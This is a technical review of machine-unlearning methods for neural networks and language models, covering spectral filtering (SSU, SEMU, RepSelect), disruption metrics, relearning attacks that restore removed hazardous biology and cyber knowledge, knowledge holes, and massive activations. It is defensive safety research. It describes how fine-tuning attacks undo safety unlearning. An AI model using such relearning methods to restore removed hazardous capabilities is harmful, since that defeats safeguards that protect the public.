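RepSelect damps the largest singular directions of an unlearning gradient before it changes the model. In *Spectral Saliency for Machine Unlearning*, Bai, Zheng and colleagues (2026) present Spectral Saliency Unlearning (SSU), which instead keeps the largest directions and discards the smallest. Both groups present their choice as a way to protect the retain set and report better results than the methods they compared against.

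### The argument for the largest directions

SSU works with any method that minimises a forgetting loss plus a retaining loss. At each training step, the combined weight gradient is G_u = G_f + G_r, where G_f comes from the forget set and G_r from the retain set. SSU computes the SVD of G_u for each weight matrix and updates the weights using only a fixed fraction of the singular components, chosen from the largest down.

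The idea came from Muon, an optimiser for ordinary training that makes all the singular values of an update equal, so that rare directions count as much as common ones. Bai and colleagues reasoned that if training benefits from amplifying weak directions, unlearning might benefit from suppressing them. To support this, they define the *forget–retain alignment* of a right singular vector v_i of G_u as

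a(v_i) = ⟨G_f v_i, G_r v_i⟩ / (‖G_f v_i‖ ‖G_r v_i‖).

This is the cosine similarity between what the two losses ask for along v_i. At 1, the same change lowers both losses. At −1, a change that lowers one raises the other. The singular value depends on the alignment because σ_i is the length of G_u v_i:

σ_i² = ‖G_f v_i‖² + ‖G_r v_i‖² + 2‖G_f v_i‖ ‖G_r v_i‖ a(v_i).

If the forget and retain parts are both long but σ_i is small, they must nearly cancel. Bai and colleagues prove that if σ_i is at most ρ times the sum of the two lengths, with ρ below about 0.71, then the alignment is at most 2ρ² − 1. For ρ = 0.1, this bound is −0.98.

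Suppose a gradient has three directions, and the two losses contribute these amounts to each:

| Direction | Forget part | Retain part | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| B | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| C | 9 | −8 | 1 |

A small step along the combined gradient lowers the forgetting loss at a rate of 10 × 6 + 5 × 5 + 1 × 9 = 94 and the retaining loss at a rate of 10 × 4 − 1 × 8 = 32. Dropping C changes these rates to 85 and 40, so the forgetting loss falls about a tenth more slowly and the retaining loss falls a quarter faster.

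A small singular value can come from a weak signal as well as from conflict. For example, a direction with a forget part of 1 and a retain part of 0 has the same singular value as C but no conflict, and SSU discards it too. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that selecting directions by alignment would be more precise, but they use singular values because measuring alignment requires computing the two gradients separately. *Geometric-disentangelment Unlearning* (2025) uses the sign of the interaction. Among the directions that matter to the retain set, it keeps the parts of the forgetting update that also lower the retain loss and discards the parts that raise it.

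According to a second result in the SSU paper, well-aligned directions have larger singular values than conflicting ones. The result assumes that G_f and G_r each have nearly equal singular values within the subspace that the update uses. It applies only if no squared singular value is more than 1.5 times the average, because otherwise the required gap in alignment would exceed 2, the largest gap possible. A gradient with singular values 10, 5 and 1 fails this condition, because its largest squared singular value is 2.4 times the average. Bai and colleagues say that spectra in this subspace are typically less heavy-tailed than in the full parameter space, but that is a much weaker condition than having nearly equal singular values.

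### What SSU achieved

The main test was to make an image classifier forget a random 10% of its CIFAR-10 training images. The ideal result is a model retrained without those images, so Bai and colleagues compared each edited model with the retrained one on four scores: accuracy on forgotten, retained and test images, and the result of a membership inference attack, which predicts whether an image was in the training data. Adding SSU to SalUn, a method that updates only the individual weights with large gradients, reduced the average gap from 1.21 to 1.10 points over five random seeds (p = 0.034).

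Most of this small gain came from the membership attack. Accuracy on the forgotten images was 97.0% with SalUn and 97.1% with SSU, compared with 94.6% for the retrained model, so SSU did not make the classifier forget more. SSU reduced the gap from 3.91 to 3.21 when half the training images had to be forgotten, and from 7.40 to 5.35 on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes. On Tiny-ImageNet, SSU brought accuracy on the forgotten images closer to the target, but test accuracy dropped from 53.3% to 51.3%, further below the retrained model's 59.9%.

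The best version on CIFAR-10 kept 70% of the singular components. Keeping 90% gave a gap of 1.15, keeping 50% gave 1.23, and keeping only the top 10% gave 1.86, well above SalUn's 1.21. These results support trimming the weakest directions rather than concentrating the edit in the few strongest. No version kept 100%, so the comparison does not show how much the trimming contributes.

SSU also improved results on image generators. Bai and colleagues removed one class at a time from a diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10 and measured the quality of the other classes by FID, a distance between generated and real images. Across five classes, the average FID fell from 20.6 with SalUn to 15.7 with SSU, and a classifier recognised the forgotten class in at most 1% of images. On Stable Diffusion, the average FID over ten classes fell from 1.55 to 1.24 with no change in forgetting, although FID rose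 for two of the ten.

SSU's language-model experiments used TOFU, a benchmark in which researchers teach a model facts about fictional authors and then try to remove some of them. SSU raised the average of the utility and forgetting scores in five of six comparisons on Llama-2-7B, by 0.0125 overall. These experiments applied the SVD only to the attention query, key and value matrices and masked individual weights elsewhere. RepSelect edits only MLP matrices, so the two methods' published language-model results come from different parts of the network.

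Bai and colleagues did not run a relearning test on SSU, which is a serious gap because SalUn, the method underlying it, has failed one. In *Unlearning's Blind Spots* (2025), SalUn reduced accuracy on a forgotten CIFAR-10 class to 0%, but a relearning attack restored it to about 95%. SSU might make SalUn's forgetting more or less durable, and its published results cannot show which.

### SEMU

Sendera, Struski and colleagues (2025), in *SEMU*, a method presented at the ICML conference, also favour the largest directions. They run an SVD on the gradient of the forget set alone and replace each weight matrix A with

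A + U_r R V_rᵀ,

where U_r and V_r hold the top r singular vectors and R is an r × r matrix that starts at zero. Training changes only R. The editor sets r by a threshold on the sum of squared singular values, as in some null-space methods. For singular values of 10, 5 and 1, a threshold of 90% gives r = 2 and leaves four numbers to train instead of nine.

Sendera and colleagues prove that this subspace captures more of the forget gradient than any other of its size. But the theorem does not involve the retain set, so it gives no reason to expect low disruption. They also treat the whole weight matrix as one long vector and subtract the part of the gradient that points along it. This blocks only one of the many directions in which the matrix can change and does little to protect any particular benign input.

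On CIFAR-100, SEMU trained about 1% as many parameters as full training and reached a test accuracy of 74.14%, compared with 74.13% for the retrained model. However, the edited model still classified 97.5% of the forgotten images correctly, compared with 73.5% for the retrained one. It kept its test accuracy mainly because the edit changed very little. When Bai and colleagues ran SEMU on Tiny-ImageNet, accuracy instead fell to about 6% on forgotten, retained and test images.

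SEMU did better on image generators, where it removed classes about as well as SalUn or slightly less well. But Sendera and colleagues had to keep every non-zero singular direction in the layers that connect the image to the prompt, because dropping some broke the model's ability to associate one concept with another. They also list as a limitation that the method works best with most of the non-zero directions included. Like the SSU results, this is evidence against relying on a few top directions.

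### The rules on one spectrum

Suppose a gradient has singular values 10, 5 and 1, and RepSelect's collapse covers all three directions. The last column of the table gives the weakest direction's share of the squared size of the update.

| Rule | Singular values after filtering | Weakest direction's share |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 10, 5, 1 | 0.8% |
| Top-two truncation, as in SSU | 10, 5, 0 | 0% |
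| Linear collapse on one side | 1, 1, 1 | 33% |
| Linear collapse on both sides, as in RepSelect's main experiments | 0.1, 0.2, 1 | 95% |

SEMU confines the edit to the top two directions here but lets training choose the values within them.

Except for truncation, every rule in the table raises the singular values to a power: 1 for the plain gradient, 0 for the one-sided collapse and −1 for the two-sided one. *Delving into Muon and Beyond* (Qi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the same family to compare optimisers, with Muon at power 0, so the one-sided collapse is Muon's update, up to scale, within the directions the collapse covers. Qi and colleagues found that Muon did not consistently beat Adam, a standard optimiser that does not use singular values, in ordinary training, so equalising the directions is not an advantage in itself.

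The best rule depends on what the edit should minimize. If that is the overall size of the weight change, the plain and truncated gradients both achieve 11.2 units of forgetting per unit of change, while the two-sided collapse achieves only 2.9. By this measure, changes along weak directions are wasted.

The order reverses if disruption is measured as the change in the layer's outputs on retain data and the retain activations have variances of 100, 25 and 1 along the same input directions. The plain and truncated gradients then produce about 1.2 units of forgetting per unit of disruption, the one-sided collapse 1.4, and the two-sided collapse 1.7, which is the most any update could produce. The argument for damping the top directions therefore depends on the retain data varying strongly along them.

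### Do the two methods rank the same directions?

SSU decomposes the combined gradient, while RepSelect's main experiments decompose the forget gradient alone, and the two decompositions can rank directions very differently. In the example with directions A, B and C, C has the largest forget part, 9, and the smallest combined value, 1. Both methods would avoid this harmful direction. RepSelect would damp C most because it is at the top of the forget spectrum, and SSU would discard it because it is at the bottom of the combined spectrum.

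This explanation works only when the retain gradient is large enough to cancel part of the forget gradient. A model trained well on the retain set starts near a minimum of the retain loss, where the retain gradient is close to zero. On the first unlearning step, the combined gradient is therefore nearly the forget gradient, and SSU keeps the directions that RepSelect damps. The retain gradient grows only once the edit begins to cause damage. SSU takes many steps, so it can respond to that damage, but RepSelect makes its whole edit in one step. The explanation also doesn't account for SEMU, which uses the largest singular directions even though it decomposes only the forget gradient.

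The disagreement is smaller than the labels "top" and "bottom" make it seem. RepSelect damps the first 512 of up to 4,096 directions, and its update is strongest around the 512th, which is still in the top eighth when there are 4,096. SSU kept the top 70% on CIFAR-10 and the top 20% on TOFU, and 20% of 4,096 directions is about 819. If both methods ranked the directions in the same order, an edit could damp the first few hundred, discard the weakest, and act mainly on those in between.

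The most direct evidence on relearning favours the lower directions. Sondej and colleagues restricted the unlearning update to one band of the forget gradient's singular directions at a time. Lower bands generally produced more forgetting, and relearning reversed less of it. For animal abuse in Qwen3.5-9B, the higher bands produced more forgetting at first, but relearning reversed more of it, so anyone comparing the bands without relearning would have wrongly favoured the higher ones.

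Two other results give less direct evidence for the same conclusion. *Spectral Unlearning* (2026) compared AdamW, which scales each weight's update separately, with SOAP, which scales updates along directions estimated from past gradients and so tends to strengthen weak ones. After relearning on a tenth of the forget set, the SOAP models had recovered less of the forgotten text under every unlearning loss tested. With RMU, SOAP also moved the activations on forget text further from their original values, so either the distance or the direction of the change could explain that result. *Ascent Fails to Forget* (2025) compared forget sets instead of optimizers. Unlearning by gradient ascent did more damage when the forget set lay along the top principal components of the influence matrix, which describes how training examples affect predictions, than when the forget set was random.

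### Are the bottom components forget-specific?

The measurements by Sondej and colleagues do not support their description of the low-variance directions as "forget-specific". They took the principal components of activations on hazardous biology text in layer 10 of Llama-3.1-8B and calculated the share of variance in the forget and retain activations along each group of components. The last row below follows by subtraction.

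| Components, by forget variance | Share of forget variance | Share of retain variance | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 19.3% | 4.5% | 4.3 |
| 11–30 | 9.4% | 3.6% | 2.6 |
| 31–100 | 14.0% | 6.3% | 2.2 |
| 101–300 | 17.2% | 9.8% | 1.8 |
| 301–400 | 5.0% | 3.6% | 1.4 |
| All others | 35.1% | 72.2% | 0.5 |

If "forget-specific" means more active on forget text than on retain text, the top components are the most forget-specific and the bottom ones the least. In a second measurement that supports this, Sondej and colleagues compared how strongly forget and retain texts activated the top ten and bottom ten of the components they analysed, across 24 combinations of model, subject and layer. In all 24, forget text activated the top ten more strongly than retain text did (1.06 to 2.20 times as strongly) and the bottom ten less strongly (0.33 to 0.88 times as strongly).

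The researchers' evidence for specificity is a list of the sentences that most strongly activate each component. Low-variance components matched details such as the name of a rotavirus strain, while high-variance ones matched broader topics such as anthrax attacks. But the researchers ranked only sentences from the forget set, so even a component that responded mostly to benign text would be listed with hazardous examples. Some of the listed sentences are also ordinary, such as one stating that the pathogen *Bordetella pertussis* is a bacterium.

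The content of the low-variance directions is better described as narrow than as forget-specific. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) provide independent evidence in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*. They used general text to rank the components of MLP matrices in OLMo-2 7B by activation variance times output-gradient variance, then deleted the lowest-ranked ones from three layers. The share of memorised passages that the model could recite exactly fell from 99.9% to 3.4%. Logical reasoning stayed at 95–106% of its original level, but factual recall without a source text fell to 74–86% and arithmetic to 66–74%. In one word problem, the edited model reproduced the original's reasoning word for word but then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. Factual recall fell most for rare facts, including a 78% drop in accuracy on companies' chief executives.

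The better argument for the lower directions is that retain activations vary little along them. On average, each of the top ten components holds 0.45% of the retain variance, while each component from 301 to 400 holds 0.036%. A weight change along one of these lower components therefore disturbs the layer's outputs on retain text about 3.5 times less than a change of the same size along a top component. The forget signal is also weaker along the lower components, so low retain variance alone does not make an edit worthwhile.

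A rough calculation from the table shows how the two effects balance. It assumes that the squared forget gradient along each component is proportional to the forget variance, that the variance is even within each row, and that disruption is the change in the layer's outputs on retain text. A single top-ten component then provides about three times as much forgetting per unit of disruption as one below the 400th, but an edit can use all 3,696 of the lower components together. For the same disruption, an update confined to the top 400 achieves 0.67 times the forgetting of the plain gradient, while one confined to the rest achieves 1.55 times. Dividing by the retain variance, which uses every component, achieves 1.84 times. On these assumptions, the top components are worth using, but only with small steps.

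The same table weakens a guarantee that Sondej and colleagues give against disruption. An update that leaves the top k directions alone cannot affect the part of a retain activation that lies in them, so protection is nearly complete when those directions hold nearly all the retain variance. But the top 400 hold only 28%. The paper also reports that the top 50 hold 36.4% of the retain variance, but its table gives 14.4% for the top 100. The 36.4% makes sense only as a share of the variance in the 400 analysed components.

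### An experiment that would decide

No published experiment compares these rules under equal conditions. A fair test would hold the model, forget set, unlearning loss and weight matrices fixed. It would vary which gradient the editor decomposes (forget, retain or combined) and what the editor does with the spectrum: leave it unchanged, keep the top directions, keep the bottom directions, keep an equal number of random directions, or collapse the spectrum. Every edit would stop at the same level of disruption, and researchers would measure forgetting before and after relearning.

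If small singular values mainly signal conflict, keeping only the largest singular directions of the combined gradient should work better than using the unfiltered gradient, even after relearning, and doing the same with the forget gradient should not. If relearning mainly restores high-variance directions, both edits should lose most of their effect. Recording each direction's alignment at every step would also show whether SSU discards conflicting directions or just weak ones.

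The relearning attack has to be strong enough to reveal differences between the methods. In *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026), an attack using plain stochastic gradient descent recovered nothing from any model, and one using the Adafactor optimiser ruined every model's general abilities. Fine-tuning on a mixture of forget and retain data was the most effective attack. The test should also target knowledge from the model's original training, because Sondej and colleagues warn that facts inserted by fine-tuning, as in TOFU, can make unlearning look more robust than it is.

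The benign tests should also include arithmetic and rare facts. Results from Merullo and colleagues suggest that edits to low-variance directions would damage these abilities first, and a disruption limit based on ordinary web text could miss that damage.

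## How is collateral disruption measured, and what does it reveal?

Researchers measure disruption by testing a model on benign material before and after an edit. They can check how well it predicts text, how often it picks the right answer to a question, or the text it generates. Each test misses some kinds of damage, so an edit that looks selective on one can look destructive on another.

### Loss and KL divergence on general text

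The test that takes the least compute is the change in loss on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Some papers report perplexity instead, which is the exponential of the average loss per token. If loss rises from 2.0 to 2.1, for example, perplexity rises from 7.4 to 8.2.

Sondej and colleagues use KL divergence instead, because they found it less noisy than loss and almost always rising during unlearning. At each position, it compares the original model's whole prediction p with the edited model's prediction q:

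KL(p‖q) = Σ_y p(y) log(p(y)/q(y)).

Loss depends only on the token that actually comes next, so an improvement at one position can hide damage at another. Suppose there are only two possible tokens, and the original model gives the correct one a probability of 0.5 at two positions. If the edited model gives it 0.6 and 0.417, the average loss is unchanged, because 0.6 × 0.417 equals 0.5 × 0.5. The KL divergence averages 0.017, which is above the limit of 0.01 that Sondej and colleagues set on 128 WikiText passages. KL divergence can't cancel out this way, but it also counts improvements as disruption.

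Measuring disruption on WikiText cannot detect damage to knowledge that its passages do not use. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (Ataee and Triantafillou, 2026) tested edited models on hazardous text, benign text from the same fields, and WikiText. After RMU edited Llama-3.1-8B, perplexity rose to about 10,000 times its original value on the hazardous text and about 100 times on the benign text from the same fields, but did not change on WikiText. Another method, Obliviate, raised perplexity by 70% on WikiText but by only 10% on the text it was supposed to remove.

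Damage is usually smaller on text less related to the target. In *PreUnlearn*, Su, Shah and Le (2026) built 100 forget sets of 50 Wikipedia passages each and applied three unlearning methods to two models. In all six combinations, perplexity rose most on the forget set, less on other passages about the same topic, and least on other topics. For gradient ascent on Llama-3.1-8B, they also wrote multiple-choice questions about the passages.

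| Passages | Perplexity after the edit, relative to before | Quiz accuracy before | Quiz accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forget set | 4.97 times | 61.4% | 52.1% |
| Same topic | 3.49 times | 57.9% | 54.3% |
| Other topics | 2.31 times | 59.0% | 56.2% |

The two measures agree on the order of the effects but suggest very different sizes. Perplexity more than tripled on passages about the same topic, while quiz accuracy fell by only 3.6 points. Gradient ascent makes particular wordings less probable, but a model can answer a quiz question correctly as long as it still ranks the right option first.

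*Forgetting Has Neighbors* (2026) explains the fading in terms of projection. In its analysis of simple unlearning methods, the damage to a benign example depends on how much of its representation lies in the span of the forget set's representations. *What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) found the same pattern in generated text, where the benign examples closest to the forget set changed most.

An editor can therefore estimate where to look for damage before running the edit. Su and colleagues trained regression models to predict the damage from features of the two texts, such as their similarity. For gradient ascent on Llama, the best model explained 82% of the variance on topics left out of its training. On another topic reserved for a final test, the three models they tried explained 57–71%.

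### Multiple-choice tests, retain sets and neighbouring facts

MMLU averages accuracy over 57 subjects. If the subjects count equally, an edit that cut accuracy in one subject from 60% to 25%, the rate expected from guessing, would lower the average by only 0.6 points. RepSelect's biology edit lowered Llama-3.1-8B's MMLU score from 64.0% to 63.8%. This small drop rules out widespread damage but not the loss of a single subject. Scores also depend on the test setup, so they are comparable only within one experiment. The same unedited model scored 71.3% in another experiment by Sondej and colleagues.

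Choosing an answer is also a different skill from producing one. When Sondej and Yang trained a model with a loss that lowered its raw score for each token of a hazardous answer, it stopped producing the answers but could still recognise them in multiple-choice questions. Some questions can also be answered by guessing from the options. The correct option was the longest in 52% of the 21 cybersecurity questions on which relearning raised accuracy, compared with 14% of seven others. The sample is small, but some of the apparent relearning may be better guessing.

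Loss on the retain set is more informative about damage near the target if the retain set comes from the same field. However, many methods train on the retain set, so a low loss may only mean that this training worked. Ko, Just and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, tested three methods that used TruthfulQA as their retain set. After the edits, the model's TruthfulQA score rose from 56.0% to between 57.5% and 60.7%, but its answers to other benign questions became much worse. Loss on documents kept out of training is a fairer test.

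The most direct test is to question the model about neighbouring facts. When Sondej and colleagues made models forget ten real people, they also recorded answers to 275 questions about ten other people. The retain set consisted of passages about those other people, so methods that train on it have an advantage. Neighbour questions can reveal large losses that general benchmarks miss, such as AlphaEdit's drop in accuracy on related subjects. But they cover only the facts that the test's designers thought to include.

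### What the model writes

RepSelect's free-answer test used ROUGE-1 recall, the share of a reference answer's words that the model reproduces. Sondej and colleagues gave each model 95 biology questions, let it write 32 tokens for each, and recorded the highest score reached during relearning. To measure disruption, they gave the edited models the first 64 tokens of 57 benign biology passages and compared the continuations with the original text.

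| Model | Benign passages | Hazardous answers after relearning |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 31.3% | 28.3% |
| RepSelect | 30.8% | 16.9% |
| NPO | 30.7% | 25.2% |
| UNDIAL | 30.7% | 25.7% |
| Gradient Difference | 31.3% | 27.3% |
| RMU | 31.1% | 27.9% |
| SimNPO | 31.3% | 28.5% |

The scores on benign passages are nearly identical, so RepSelect's extra forgetting did not come from a general loss of the ability to write about biology.

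Forgetting looks much less complete in this table than in the main results, which give the probability of a reference answer per token. To calculate it, the evaluator supplies all the correct earlier tokens before each prediction. Small reductions multiply over a long answer, so a 13% cut per token on animal abuse leaves about 0.1% of the original probability over 50 tokens (0.87⁵⁰).

The difference between the measures is just as large when both come from the biology questions. After relearning, RepSelect's per-token probability was 3.8%, compared with 16.8% for the original model. Over a ten-token answer, the probability of the exact wording would be about three million times lower, but the ROUGE-1 score fell by only 40%. The original model would produce that wording only about twice in 100 million attempts. Most correct answers use other words, so ROUGE-1 is the better guide to what a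 user would see.

ROUGE can still understate or overstate forgetting. Common words and words repeated from the question count as matches, so a model that knows nothing about the answer would score above zero. A score of 16.9% may therefore reflect more forgetting than it seems to. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, warns that models with good ROUGE and perplexity scores can still reveal the forgotten knowledge in a paraphrase, and recommends using another language model to judge the meaning of the answers.

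A judge can also help detect general damage. In *Learning What to Forget* (2026), a judge compares answers from the original and edited models without being told which is which. The paper also measures repetition, because aggressive unlearning often makes a model repeat itself.

### Comparing edits at equal disruption

Almost every unlearning method has a setting for edit strength, and a stronger edit usually causes more forgetting and more disruption. If researchers compare two methods at different levels of disruption, the one that causes more forgetting may do so only because its setting was higher.

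At the extreme, a model stops showing the unwanted behaviour because it is too broken to do anything. You, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring and Bridging Knowledge Holes in Unlearned Multimodal Large Language Models*, applied NPO to LLaVA-1.5-7B, which takes both images and text. The share of harmful requests it answered fell from 65% to 0%, a perfect forgetting score. But it also scored zero on all three tests of general ability, including POPE, which asks yes-or-no questions about images and on which guessing would have scored well above zero. The model didn't refuse benign requests, but its answers received the lowest possible rating. This result is little evidence of how NPO performs at a sensible strength.

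Sondej and colleagues avoid the problem by giving every method the same KL limit and using the last version of the model that stays within it. Su and colleagues instead divide the damage by the forgetting:

ρ = log(benign perplexity after / before) / log(forget-set perplexity after / before).

The ratio is 0 when an edit does no damage to benign text and 1 when it damages benign text as much as the target. The average perplexities in the earlier table give ratios of about 0.78 for passages on the same topic and 0.52 for other topics, so gradient ascent was not very selective. Comparing edits of different strengths by this ratio is fair only if the ratio stays constant as an edit gets stronger.

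The usefulness of a shared limit also depends on the text used to measure disruption. A WikiText limit favors a method that concentrates its damage near the target over one that spreads the same damage widely. RMU's edit in the TRIAGE experiments would have passed any such limit, even though it raised perplexity a hundredfold on benign text from the same fields as the target.

### Does disruptive forgetting last?

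Sondej and Yang's finding that only non-disruptive forgetting survives relearning comes from 50 unlearning runs on Llama-3.1-8B, using cybersecurity questions from WMDP. In each run, they recorded the model's accuracy on the hazardous questions when its loss on the retain set had risen by 0.1%. They then continued unlearning, and afterward fine-tuned the model on related facts until accuracy stopped rising. Relearning usually reversed the forgetting after the 0.1% point, but it never raised accuracy above the recorded value.

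The threshold is uncertain because Sondej and Yang found it by trial and error, picking the highest value for which the pattern held in these runs. A new set of runs might give a lower one. Very low thresholds also make the claim almost trivial. At zero, the claim would be only that relearning does not make the model more accurate than it was originally.

The evidence is also correlational. Forgetting before the threshold always comes earliest in a run, so timing could explain the pattern just as well as disruption. Sondej and colleagues later found that longer RepSelect runs were less robust and suggested that later updates are less robust than earlier ones. All 50 runs used variants of CIR, though with different losses and settings, so the threshold may not apply to other methods.

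Another possible explanation is that accuracy had already reached the guessing rate, leaving no room for further lasting forgetting. Sondej and Yang considered this for a separate CIR run in which they allowed 1% disruption and gained little, but rejected it because the probability of generating the hazardous answers was still falling.

RepSelect's results under different KL limits seem to contradict the threshold. Sondej and colleagues repeated the biology experiment with limits from 0.003 to 0.3 and let each method run for up to 100 epochs to reach them. As the limit rose, the answer probability after relearning fell from 7.7% to 0.5% with RepSelect, but never went below 11.0% with the other methods.

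The two experiments measured disruption differently, but the measures can be roughly converted. If the original model's predictions match the true frequencies of the next token, the expected rise in loss equals the KL divergence. With an average loss of 2 per token, a 0.1% rise is 0.002, which is below the tightest limit of 0.003. On this estimate, all the RepSelect models had exceeded the 0.1% threshold, yet allowing more disruption still produced more lasting forgetting.

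At the loosest limits, some of that forgetting probably came from general damage. The original model scored 0.713 on MMLU. With RepSelect, the score stayed between 0.687 and 0.704 for limits up to 0.03, but fell to 0.614 at 0.1 and 0.494 at 0.3. At 0.3, the model had lost nearly half its margin over random guessing. Ten epochs of fine-tuning on hazardous biology might not repair that damage, so a low answer probability afterward is weak evidence of selective forgetting.

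General damage does not explain the results at tighter limits. At the standard limit of 0.01, RepSelect's answer probability after relearning was 3.8%, compared with 7.7% at 0.003, while MMLU remained close to the original. The two findings therefore conflict if the 0.1% threshold is a general law, but not if it describes only the CIR runs that produced it. The directions of an edit may matter more than the total disruption, which would also explain why looser limits helped the other methods so little. To separate the effects of disruption and timing, researchers could vary the step size so that the same disruption occurs early in some runs and late in others.

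### Knowledge holes

Ko and colleagues use the term *knowledge hole* for a benign question that the original model answers well but the edited model answers badly. The question must be well formed, and the forget set must not contain its answer. They looked for such questions near the target by taking keywords from the forget set and having a language model write harmless questions about them. For example, an instruction to make a bomb by mixing two substances might lead to a question about mixing ingredients in cooking.

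A language model rated Zephyr-7B's answers to 105 questions on a scale from 1 to 10. After RMU removed hazardous biology knowledge from Zephyr-7B, the average rating fell from 7.8 to 4.5, and 46% of the answers received the lowest rating. The edited model could not give a coherent answer about how virology relates to medicine and biochemistry, but its MMLU score fell only from 58.5% to 57.4%.

Ko and colleagues also trained a second model to find questions on wider topics that the edited model would answer badly. In that set, 98.7% of RMU's answers received the lowest rating. Users would not necessarily see failures at anything like that rate, because the researchers had kept only questions that produced the worst answers during the search. The original model's answers to the same questions averaged 7.7, so the set does show that such failures exist.

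The holes were hard to repair. Ko and colleagues fine-tuned one edited model on the failed questions, which raised its rating on the keyword questions from 3.5 to 7.5. But the share of harmful answers rose from 0% to 10%, and a new search still found questions with an average rating of 1.5. They also added the failed questions to the retain set and repeated the edit from the start. Over three rounds, the rating on the keyword questions went from 3.5 to 6.1, then 2.4, then 4.7.

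You et al. found that gaps in a model's abilities can also follow the form of the forgotten text. They took patterns from harmful answers, such as a numbered list of steps or the phrase "fill A with B", and used them in 800 prompts about harmless topics such as cooking and event planning. The table includes MMVet, a test of general ability with images, and SPAR, the remedy they propose. PO trains the model to say that it doesn't know the answer.

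| Model | Edit | Harmful requests answered | MMVet score | Quality of benign answers (1–10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | None | 65.0% | 23.8 | 7.17 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | PO | 5.4% | 23.4 | 3.96 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | RMU | 0.0% | 25.3 | 1.47 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | SPAR | 0.0% | 25.4 | 7.07 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | None | 17.0% | 47.3 | 7.19 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | PO | 5.6% | 56.9 | 2.67 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | RMU | 0.0% | 44.3 | 1.19 |
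| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | SPAR | 80.3% | 54.0 | 7.16 |

The damage from RMU barely shows in MMVet scores, but LLaVA's score on VizWiz, another general test made up of blind users' questions about their photographs, fell from 39.6 to 31.7. You et al. did not compare the edits at matched levels of disruption, so gentler settings might have done less damage.

SPAR uses a filter like the one in Minor Component Unlearning. It weakens the top two singular directions in the activations before computing the forgetting loss, so the loss puts less pressure on generic patterns. The directions come from a frozen copy of the model fine-tuned on benign data. SPAR also trains the model to predict the ordinary words in harmful answers, with names and other specific terms masked. This worked on LLaVA, but it made Qwen answer far more harmful requests than before.

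You et al. suggest that Qwen's refusals were among the generic patterns that the filter protected, and that its shorter activation vectors made content harder to separate from form. The model answered 80.3% of harmful requests when the filter used two directions and 43.0% when it used one. With no filter, it still answered 18.7%, slightly more than the original model, so the filter was not the only problem. The extra training on ordinary words may have undone the forgetting.

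Neither group tested CIR or RepSelect. The closest evidence is RepSelect's ROUGE test on benign biology passages, but that test measures whether a model can continue an existing text, whereas the knowledge holes appeared when models had to answer questions.

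## Why can the leading principal component be the wrong direction?

Most of the methods in the preceding sections first rank directions by variance, or by a singular value that behaves much like it. This ranking depends only on how far the vectors spread along each direction. Activations can spread widely for reasons unrelated to the meaning of the text, and the spread along a direction does not measure how much the model's output depends on it.

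### Massive activations

In many language models, a few coordinates of the residual stream take enormous values at a few tokens, often including the first. These *massive activations* are largely the same whatever the text is about. Early MLP layers produce them, and later attention heads put much of their weight on the tokens that carry them. This pattern is called an attention sink.

A few tokens with very large activations can determine the first principal component. Suppose one token in a hundred has the value 100 along some direction and the other 99 have the value 0, while all tokens vary along a second direction with variance 1. The variance along the first direction is 0.01 × 0.99 × 100² = 99. The first principal component therefore captures 99% of the variance, even though 99 out of 100 tokens have the same value along it.

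In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) measured the first component's share of the variance in Pythia-160M, a small open model with twelve layers numbered from 0. They also ran the same text through three untrained versions with random weights.

| Activations | Trained model | Untrained models |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 5.0% | 4.5–4.9% |
| Layer 1 | 21.0% | 4.2–4.9% |
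| Layer 2 | 59.4% | 3.9–5.0% |
| Layers 3–6 | 92.4–93.3% | 3.7–4.9% |
| Layer 9 | 78.1% | 4.1–4.6% |
| Layer 11 | 64.0% | 4.1–4.4% |
| After final normalisation | 6.0% | 3.9–4.1% |

In the middle layers of the ten models that Delisle and Tan studied, the first component held between 70% and 99.9% of the variance. Untrained models with the same architecture lack this dominant component, so it must come from training. It persists through the middle layers because the residual stream is a running sum. A few huge token vectors dominate the variance until the final normalisation rescales every token's vector to a similar length.

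Such a component can also mislead someone choosing which directions to protect during an edit. In the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B, it accounts for 97% of the variance, so a rule that protects enough directions to cover 95% would protect only this one.

Some weight matrices are less prone to this problem because most transformers normalise the residual stream before passing it to a module. This normalisation may be why no single component dominated the RepSelect measurements in layer 10 of the same model.

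### Variance, meaning and effect

Delisle and Tan tested how much content the first component carries by training simple classifiers on four tasks, such as recognising the topic of a news story or the sentiment of a review. Across eight models, average accuracy ranged from 79% to 86% with the full activation and from 38% to 40% with only the first component, compared with about 35% for random guessing. Removing the component from the full activation changed accuracy by less than 0.2 points in every model.

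Delisle and Tan tested whether a direction with so little content is safe to delete. They fixed each token's value along the component at the average over all tokens and, separately, at the average for the token's position in the text. The table gives the loss on ordinary text.

| Model | Unedited | First component fixed at overall average | Fixed at average for each position | Random direction fixed |
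|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 3.93 | 4.73 | 3.93 | 3.94 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 3.15 | 3.69 | 3.29 | 3.16 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.60 | 4.61 | 2.60 | 2.60 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 2.58 | 8.44 | 4.44 | 2.59 |

For Qwen, the rise in loss increases perplexity from 13 to about 4,600. Substituting the overall average also badly damages Llama, but substituting the average for each position does not. Llama therefore needs a very large value at the first token, and that value can be the same for any text. An editor who mistook this component for the target subspace and deleted it would badly damage the model and leave the directions for the unwanted behaviour in place.

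The leading component's share of the variance does not predict the damage either. It accounts for 96–97% of the variance in both Llama-3.1-8B and Pythia-1.4B, but holding it constant raised the loss by 2.01 in Llama and 0.55 in Pythia. In Gemma-2-9B, deleting the second component slightly lowered the loss, from 2.76 to 2.67.

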